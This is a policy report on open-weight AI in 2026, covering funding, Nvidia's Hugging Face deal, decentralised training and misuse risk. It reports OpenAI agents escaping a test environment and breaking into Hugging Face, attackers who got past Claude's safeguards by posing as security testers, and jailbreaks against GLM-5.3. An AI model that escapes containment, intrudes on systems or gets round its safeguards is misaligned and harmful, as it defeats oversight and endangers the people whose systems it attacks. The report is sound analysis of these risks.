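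The order probably had little effect on Mistral's valuation. Dina (2026), in *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation*, reported on the day of the order that Mistral was already discussing a round of about €3 billion at about €20 billion. It later raised the same sum at a slightly higher valuation. The cut-off may still have kept hesitant investors in the deal over the summer, and it gave Mistral a better sales pitch.

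Mistral is spending heavily on data centres, including €1.2 billion on one in Sweden. According to Mint's *Mistral's €3 billion open AI bet*, Arthur Mensch says customers want to be sure of getting a better model in a year, and that Mistral can guarantee this only by continuing to train its own. A downloaded model comes with no such guarantee, so Mistral's is useful to customers who fear that other developers will stop publishing their models. It is worth paying for only if Mistral's next models are good enough.

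Reflection AI gives a better idea of what a few billion dollars can buy. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded the American company in 2024, and it raised $2 billion the following year. In October it published the weights of its model Beam, which it says does about as well on advanced reasoning tests as GLM 5.2, a leading Chinese open model released in June. That would put a new company about four months behind. Reflection also signed billion-dollar computing deals with SpaceX and the cloud provider Nebius, so the $2 billion was only part of the cost.

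The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) reports that Reflection has held talks about raising another $2.5 billion at a valuation of $25 billion, but the talks may not lead to a deal. Reflection will need more money if it wants to catch up. Marshall's *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026) compares the companies' self-reported scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work by typing commands. Neither Beam nor Meta's larger Muse Spark Open matched the best Chinese models.

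Chinese developers have also attracted more money. The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* cites Bloomberg reports from October that DeepSeek was close to raising at least 80 billion yuan ($12 billion), up from an original target of 50 billion, and that Moonshot had closed a round that valued it at $50 billion. Investors are funding open-weight AI, but they are putting the most money into companies that answer to the Chinese government, which does little to reassure a European ministry that wants protection from both the United States and China.

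### Public and charitable money

Governments bought shares in Mistral's funding round. The EU's Scaleup Europe Fund, managed by the investment firm EQT, co-led the round, and Luxembourg and the French state investment bank Bpifrance took part. The announcement gives only the total raised, so it is unclear how much was public money.

Other public funding is smaller or not yet available. Britain announced its sovereign AI fund of up to £500 million in 2025, before either incident. The full amount is about a fifth of what Mistral raised in September. As of early December, developers could not yet spend any of the EU's proposed sovereignty funding.

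The most ambitious charitable project is Marin, which began at Stanford University in 2024 and publishes its weights, code and data recipe. In September 2026, Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's full-time engineers, announced that the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, had donated the computing for a new model with 535 billion weights (*Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). Open Athena expected the main phase of training to end on 1 December. Anyone can watch the run online, and the team predicted the model's score on a standard benchmark in advance, so outsiders can check how well the team understands its own method.

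Marin's training run is further from the frontier than its 535 billion weights suggest. The model uses only 23 billion of them for each token and trains on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10^24 operations by the usual estimate. The larger Apertus model took more than twice as many to train. Marin should be valuable to researchers studying how a large model learns, but a hospital looking to replace Claude would probably do better with Beam or Ergo.

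### Did investors leave the closed labs?

Investors stayed with the closed labs, though OpenAI settled for less than it wanted. Bloomberg reported in September that it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By 6 November it had received about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion and hoped for at most $20 billion in total, according to Infobae's *OpenAI recibió USD 11.000 millones de una ronda* (2026). That valuation was still 47% higher than in March, when OpenAI raised $122 billion.

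The reported reasons for the smaller round don't include the cut-off or the escape. *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, a Bloomberg story in the Hindustan Times, attributes the smaller round to worries about the cost of AI infrastructure and about new obstacles to building data centres after the US midterm elections. The *Wall Street Journal*, as cited by Infobae, also mentions disappointing results at Google, Amazon and Intel, and compares OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter to $11.6 billion, while OpenAI's grew by about 18% to $6.7 billion. That quarter ended before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

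The incidents could have done some damage indirectly by making American voters more hostile to AI. But investors also became more cautious about Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Those considering its planned stock market listing were discussing a value of $1.2 to $1.3 trillion, down from $1.5 trillion. Investors who wanted to punish OpenAI for what happened in July would have had no reason to mark down Anthropic too. Investors could also back both open and closed AI, as the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz did by joining both OpenAI's and Mistral's funding rounds.

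Even OpenAI's reduced first instalment was about three times Mistral's whole round. The gap in infrastructure is much wider. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, by the *Financial Times*' count after their first-quarter results. At almost $2 billion a day, they would spend the equivalent of Mistral's round in less than two days. Much of this money is for serving customers and for ordinary cloud business, so the total exaggerates the gap in research. Still, a developer that can train a good model but not run it for millions of people has to rent capacity, often from one of these four companies.

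### Nvidia buys Hugging Face

The largest deal in open AI after June was Nvidia's agreement on 3 September to buy the website Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, subject to approval by regulators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts the price at about 86 times revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million. The money would go to Hugging Face's owners, so it would not directly pay for any new model.

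In 2025, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued the company at $7 billion, according to Lilly's *It's Official* (2026). Lilly adds that he had called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI". In the summer of 2026, Delangue approached Nvidia himself. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* reports that he told CNBC the company needed more resources, scale and visibility. He also said the July attack had made it more important to support wider use of open AI. The attack may have affected his timing, but an offer of nearly twice the 2025 valuation would have tempted most owners.

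Huang has promised that Hugging Face will keep hosting models from every developer and will support rival clouds and chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the hosting promise, because it gains when people download Qwen, Mistral or Ergo and run them on Nvidia hardware.

Nvidia's interests are less reassuring on rival chips. It could keep the site formally open while making its own hardware the default or giving less attention to software that helps models run on AMD's chips. It might also learn early which models and chips companies were trying out. Customers could not easily prove that any of this broke a promise to stay open. Regulators could make the promises firmer by writing them into their approval.

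The purchase helps people who fear OpenAI, because it gives Hugging Face a rich owner that doesn't depend on closed models, and better infrastructure might make another intrusion less likely. Users can also leave more easily than a closed lab's customers, because weights are files that another site can host. The purchase hardly changes the US government's power over the platform, since Hugging Face was already an American company.

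For anyone worried about concentrated power, the purchase makes things worse. Nvidia supplies the chips for nearly half of sovereign AI infrastructure projects and owns shares in Mistral and Reflection, and its chief executive's foundation is paying for Marin. Nvidia will now also own the main place where people find open models. This concentration differs from the one Delangue warned about and is perhaps milder, but it means that a change of mind at one company could hurt most of the open-weight movement at once.

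### Training a model without a data centre

Some decentralists want to avoid large funders altogether by pooling computers that many people already own. The obstacle is the internet connection between them.

During training, many machines work on different pieces of text at the same time. After each step, every machine has a list of suggested changes, one number for each weight in the model. The machines average their lists before the next step so that their copies of the model stay identical. Inside a data centre, fast cables make the delay from this exchange almost unnoticeable.

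Suppose a model has 10 billion weights, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number. The weights take up 20 gigabytes, or 160 billion bits, so a connection that carries 100 million bits a second needs 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, to send them. If the computing for each step takes ten seconds and the weights are sent at every step, the machines would spend more than 99% of their time waiting. A run of 100,000 steps would take less than 12 days of computing and about five years of sending.

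Low-communication methods let each machine train alone for many steps and then share only the total change to the model's weights. With 500 steps between exchanges, a machine computes for 5,000 seconds and sends for 1,600, so communication adds about a third to the training time. Total communication time falls from five years to less than four days.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025) explains that such training works because of DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. They found that letting machines train for 500 steps between exchanges reduced the quality of the model only slightly. The loss grows as more machines join, because their copies of the model drift apart while they train alone. With eight machines instead of one, about a third of the computing is wasted. By a simple extrapolation, 10,000 machines would need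 six times as much computing as a data centre to get the same result.

#### Sending less, or splitting the model

Participants can also shrink the lists of changes they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights this way. From each block of 4,096 changes, a machine sends only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction that shrinks a full update from 288 gigabytes to about 2. The machine saves what it didn't send and adds it to the next round, so small changes eventually get through.

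These methods require every participant to hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B, each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Anyone could join in principle, but hardly anyone owns that much hardware. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, splits the model so that each participant holds a few layers, runs them, and passes the intermediate results to the next machine. Each participant then needs only one chip, at about $1.25 an hour, but the machines have to exchange data constantly rather than occasionally.

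*Agora* (2026) describes the most convincing test of this approach so far. Pluralis Research trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days on 330 contributor machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined and left throughout. The run got 63% as much training out of its computing power as an ordinary data centre run would have, and the model was almost as good. No participant ever held all the weights, so a group could use this method to train a model that none of its members can copy or publish alone, which is almost the opposite of what open-weight advocates want.

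#### How far behind the frontier

The table covers the largest runs, with the computing estimated from active weights and tokens as for Marin above.

| Run | Weights (billions) | Training tokens | Operations (approximate) | Who took part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved sites | Lidin and colleagues |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | Lidin and colleagues |
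| Covenant-72B | 72 | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight B200 chips | Lidin and colleagues |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly consumer | *Agora* |
| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | 100 | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 rented chips in five data centres | Cruz |

Orion-100B has the most weights but received the least training. Macrocosmos stopped the training run after about two days to save money, and Cruz presents it as a demonstration of the system. At about 9,000 tokens a second, the run would have needed nearly four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on.

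Covenant-72B is the best finished model in the table. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. Llama 2 did better on most of the other tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Clark has a stake in a frontier lab, but the scores support his assessment.

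Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the computing of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold, so at those rates decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch did not expect this to happen this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. If a network grew as large as Folding@home, the volunteer project that simulates proteins, it could train a model on the scale of GPT-4.

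Progress since then looks slower than the trend. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, used less than twice as much computing as Consilience, and the later runs in the table are smaller. Marin's run on donated chips is about five times larger than Covenant-72B, and one wealthy donor has so far done more for fully open training than all the pooled computers.

The groups behind these runs have also changed direction. Nous Research wrote in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it was moving "from provability to performance" and would train several new models in parallel. Prime Intellect trained a later model, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralised setting. Sacra's *Prime Intellect* puts the company's total funding at $150 million and its revenue at $100 million. The revenue comes from renting out chips and from services for companies that train or run their own models. Investors value Prime Intellect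 at $1 billion, but its business doesn't require training a frontier model over the internet.

Covenant's run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in cryptocurrency. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the team then left the network, dismissing its decentralisation as theatre, and describes plans to train a model with a trillion weights on the part of the network the team had used. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a model with 10 billion weights produced there by August. Participants competed for 70 days to improve the current best version, and 203 of their 2,163 challenges succeeded.

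Decentralised runs are also easier to interrupt than the name implies. Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through storage from Cloudflare, an American company, and Orion's chips were all in the United States. An order to Cloudflare could have stopped Covenant's training until the team moved to another provider. Frontier labs can also use these methods to connect their own sites. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem* describes a run spread over about a dozen sites that together draw 10 gigawatts, though Epoch AI, which published it, expects developers to build much larger single data centres first.

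Pooled computers seem better suited to improving an existing model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Separate machines can produce these attempts and send back only the text, which takes far less bandwidth than sharing changes to every weight. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, but it still relied on a large company to publish the base model, Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B.

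## What does wider release of model weights do to the risk of misuse?

When a developer publishes a base model for volunteers to improve, criminals can use it too. Published weights give attackers roughly the capabilities that closed labs' customers had four to seven months earlier, without the monitoring or lasting safeguards. The evidence that this matters is strongest for hacking, where open models improved quickly in 2026. It is weaker for biological weapons, where the main laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI but used models that are now more than a year old. Defenders gain from open weights too, and which side gains more probably depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws that models find.

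### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single number. The lag for each day is the time since the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day.

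Every score has a margin of error, so the researchers resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. This test is generous, and requiring the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's raises the average lag to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. That was above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025. By the stricter test, K2.6 was five months behind on the day it was released, and the lag kept growing until a better open model came out.

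Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, so Epoch thinks its figure may understate the gap. Labs also don't always release their strongest models, and outsiders can't score the ones they hold back. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that hosting companies sometimes run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

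CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers. On a public programming benchmark, the model scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The private test may have been harder, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which ranks models using one mostly public index, put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind.

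#### The lag in hacking

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models at cyberattacks, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave the models 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. Among the open-weight models, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

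AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model for hacking even at release. AISI considers this comparison weaker because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks, and a model may stall because it loses track of a long plan, not because it can't hack.

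AISI estimated that, overall, open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that the estimate applies only to hacking and doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump closed models made in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* provided the first public evidence on that question in the autumn. It placed GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's hacking index in October, six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

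| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
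| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### When July's frontier can be downloaded

If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, they will match the best closed models of July 2026 between November 2026 and February 2027. Those closed models include GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

The autumn's results point to the later part of that range. GLM-5.3, released in late August, was at about the closed frontier of February. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 scored 32%, according to CAISI. The leading American models averaged more than twice that, 76.2%, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

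On other tests, the gap between open and closed models is already small. The testing company Vals had models attack simulated company networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, and OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 in tokens, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol. A criminal who needs only the skills these tests measure wouldn't gain much by waiting for open models to match the most advanced closed ones.

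Closed models have meanwhile improved. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network with better security and no deliberately planted way in. The two newest OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An open model that had fully caught up with GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably fail too. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers in September, so if the lag stays the same, an open-weight model would match its abilities between January and April 2027. AISI says it has no evidence that progress is slowing, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

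### What publication removes

The lag matters because an open model is more useful to a criminal than a closed one of equal ability. AISI points out that a developer that publishes weights can no longer recall the model, monitor requests or close accounts, and that users can often easily remove the model's refusals.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that Claude had done most of the work. The attackers got past its safeguards partly by pretending to be security testers. Anthropic then noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the targets, so a company can still respond when the safeguards on a closed model fail. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own servers, Anthropic would not have seen the activity and would have had no accounts to close.

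Government tests of Chinese open models found weak safeguards even when testers made no attempt to remove them. GLM-5.2 refused most of the thirty openly malicious hacking questions CAISI sent it, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether these answers were correct, so this result measures the model's caution rather than its ability. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objecting.

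Anthropic's staff tested GLM-5.3 in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts and never worked against the protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and presumably knows its own defences better than anyone, but the result is plausible. It matters less than it seems to because someone who holds the weights doesn't need to trick the model. Better refusals in GLM-5.3 would mostly have slowed down people who rent access to it.

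### What still limits misuse

A downloaded model is useless without computers to run it. At one byte (8 bits) per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 2.8 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's B200 chip has at most 192 gigabytes, so the weights alone would require 15 chips. Renting two servers with eight chips each would cost around $100 an hour at the prices that participants in decentralised training pay. That is too much for a teenager looking for something to do, but a ransomware gang or a state could easily afford it.

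GLM-5.3 is smaller than K3, though reports of its size differ. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion weights, and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives 700 billion for the base model. One such server could hold it at either size. Memory is therefore less of an obstacle for GLM-5.3, which scores higher than K3 for hacking on Epoch's index. Memory will also become less of an obstacle over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer matched frontier performance within a year.

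Most people who use open models avoid the hardware problem by renting them from hosting companies, which can watch for abuse and close accounts. In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team reported that malware it linked to Russian military intelligence was using Hugging Face's hosted service to ask Alibaba's Qwen model for commands to run on infected computers. Hugging Face, not Alibaba, controlled that copy of Qwen. Hosts are an obvious place to start for governments that want to limit misuse of open models without banning publication, although hosts can't stop anyone who runs a model on their own machines.

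Attackers also face defended networks, which the tests mostly leave out. Even Zero Energy had no human defenders and ran software without the latest security fixes, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove a model could get past a capable security team, but many hospitals and town councils don't have one.

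### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of releasing an open model as the harm it would add beyond what people could already do with closed models and other tools such as search engines. A test that finds a dangerous ability in the model doesn't establish how much harm its release would add, because people may already be able to do the same thing without it.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing how much open models add to the risk of misuse. An analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then works out how much of that harm happens without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse and asks how easily defenders could adapt. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions behind the conclusion. Kapoor and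 colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. The clearest case of added harm was fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had made much easier to produce.

Judging each model by what it adds to those already public can miss risk that builds up over successive releases. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, and K3 scored 32% a month later. Moonshot could fairly have said that K3 added only about eleven points to what was already public. The next developer could say the same, and after a few more releases open models would have reached a dangerous level without any single release seeming to add much. Comparing each model with what was public a year earlier would show the accumulated increase.

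Once GLM-5.3 is public, withholding a weaker model protects nobody. Amazon could use this argument to defend releasing Ergo, if Ergo really is worse at hacking than GLM-5.3.

#### Hacking

In the summer of 2026, criminals could already use closed models with filters, older open models and ordinary hacking tools. Fasano and colleagues argue that GLM-5.3 added something significant, because it could build a complete attack by itself and came without effective safeguards. Anthropic had made the same kind of ability available in April with Mythos Preview, but only to selected defenders. The risk from GLM-5.3 should therefore be compared with what criminals could already do using public models, and on that comparison it probably did add to the risk.

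The record of actual attacks is less clear. The Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department suffered AI-assisted attacks in the autumn, according to The Jakarta Post, which doesn't say what models the attackers used. Many of the best-documented cases involve closed models, but this is partly because labs keep logs and publish reports about the accounts they close. Nobody keeps such logs for a model on a criminal's own server. The small number of known cases involving open models is therefore weak evidence either that they are safe or that criminals have been using them in secret.

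The *International AI Safety Report 2026* left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI in cybersecurity. Most results since then have been about attack, but the institutes that published them test attack because successful intrusions are easier to measure than prevented ones.

#### Biology

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Developers who publish a model's weights can't rely on such safeguards.

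*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, that tested whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work. The 153 participants attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

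With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the margin of error included no effect. The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn a novice into a competent virologist. It provides little evidence about people who already have training, who may benefit more from a faster answer to a technical problem.

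The lag makes the trial more relevant to open models than to closed ones. OpenAI's o3, a leading closed model when the trial began, scored 147.3 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.5, an open model, passed that score in January 2026. If general ability carries over to biology, the trial gives a rough idea of how much the open models of early 2026 would help a novice. It doesn't give one for the open models of December, and no comparable trial with 2026 models has settled the question.

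Someone who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which published weights don't supply, and some suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. On present evidence, the added risk from open weights is more certain in hacking, but it would be far worse in biology if it turned out to be real, as Amodei argued in July. It therefore makes sense to demand stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model that is good at biology than one that is good at code, even though the trial was reassuring.

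### What developers can do before they publish

Since developers can't correct a published model, the useful precautions come before publication.

#### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove dangerous material from a model's training data so that the model doesn't learn it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The models did much worse on questions about those threats and no worse on other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the older methods the team compared.

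This is the most promising result for open weights so far, but the models were hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model may be able to work out more of what its developers left out. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering would therefore delay a determined group with good sources more than it would stop one.

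Filtering the text used to train a base model would probably do less against hacking. A model learns to find flaws in software by learning to program, and few customers want a model that can't program. According to eWeek, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got all the improvement from later stages of training. Filtering the base model's training text would not have prevented that improvement.

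#### Testing the worst case

OpenAI used a more demanding test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained the model to be as harmful as it could in biology and hacking, assuming somebody else would. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reported that even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that was itself below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. Compared with existing open models, it was slightly more capable in biology and not much more capable in hacking. OpenAI published the weights based on these comparisons.

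The test measures marginal risk directly, and other developers could copy it. But OpenAI set the threshold and judged the result itself. The result may also become outdated, because users may later combine the model with better tools. In the July test of GLM-5.2, CAISI left the model's refusals in place, so its figures show how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone. To find out what malicious users could do with a published model, an institute has to assume they can remove its refusals.

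Governments can also test a foreign model before its weights come out, if the developer sells access first. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3 in mid-July and planned to publish the weights at the end of the month. CAISI (2026) published a preliminary British and American assessment on 23 July, before the planned release, but had no power to delay it. In the United States, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing frontier models' cyber risk doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This is an odd omission, because a review is most useful when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

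#### Staged release

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai said it would use the delay to test the model and strengthen its controls, and it worked with vetted security partners. A month later, Anthropic's testers were unimpressed by the controls. The partners may have fixed some flaws during the delay, but two weeks is short for organisations that take months to install updates.

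Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview suggests what a longer delay can achieve. From April it gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3's weights came out more than four months later. An open developer could also let defenders use a model for several months before publishing its weights. During those months the model would be closed, so its users would depend on the developer, and a rival might publish first. But people who want open weights mainly so that nobody can withdraw them would lose little by waiting a few months.

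### What defenders gain

Defenders don't always need the best model, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July showed, and open models are often cheaper. In AISI's comparison, on tasks that both models reliably solved, the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, says such prices give defenders a strong incentive to use open models, The Geek reports. Cisco's open-weight Antares models search code for vulnerabilities. AISI needs models' weights for some of its safety research.

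Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argues that a system that stops one attack can then fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated. According to The Next Web, he objects that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that fast.

Delangue and Papadatos are probably both right, but about different victims. Delangue's argument applies to companies that can repair their own software overnight, while Papadatos's applies to hospitals, which run scanners and record systems written by other companies and may not be able to switch them off for an update. Even quick updates leave a gap between when developers publish a fix and when users receive it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks during that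 gap. Software makers can reduce this risk by shortening the gap.

A cheap open model helps large software makers and well-staffed security teams defend themselves, but it also helps criminals attack everyone else. Governments could reduce that risk by paying for security updates in hospitals and councils. The updates would be useful whether or not open weights become more widely available, because closed models also leak and get jailbroken.

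### More developers in more countries

Demand for sovereign and open AI also increases the number of organisations that train powerful models, which raises the risk even if none of them publishes anything. Every lab that tests capable agents has to keep them from escaping the test environment. OpenAI failed to do this in July with far more money than a national AI programme has. A new lab with a smaller security team and a political deadline would be more likely to fail.

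Publication adds another problem, because attackers can use the most capable model that anyone releases. Suppose each of five labs has a 5% chance per year of publishing a model that turns out to be seriously dangerous. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 23%, and with ten such labs it is about 40%. The 5% is only an illustration, and real labs' mistakes aren't independent, because labs watch one another and share methods. But careful labs can't reduce the total risk much by taking more care if the careless ones don't change.

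Safety practice varies widely among the developers that now lead in open weights, including among Chinese labs. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for testing, while K3 was released with safeguards that did not block offensive hacking. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking attempts better than other open models.

Most sovereign models add almost no marginal risk yet, because Apertus and its peers are far behind the open models that criminals can already download. That would change if Germany got its three frontier labs, or if other governments paid for models that could compete with GLM or Kimi. A ministry that funds such a lab could require it to run the worst-case test before publishing a model and to let AISI or a similar institute repeat the test. Testing would cost little compared with training the model, and a new lab could use existing methods.

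## Would a more serious incident spread control over AI or concentrate it?

A worse incident than those of 2026 would probably both concentrate control and spread it. The government of the country where it happened would tighten its control over the labs, while companies and countries that feared losing access would look for models of their own. The June cut-off and the July escape did little physical harm, so they show how people react to a warning but not how they would react to deaths. The response would depend largely on whether a lab had lost control of a model or a government had withdrawn one, and on whether an open-weight model had caused the harm.

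### What earlier disasters led to

Disasters have often produced stronger central regulation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) gives two American examples. The Federal Aviation Administration was a response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, the deadliest air accident up to then. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation, only after unemployment had peaked at 10%. Both reforms gave the federal government more power over the rules but left airlines and banks as competing private companies.

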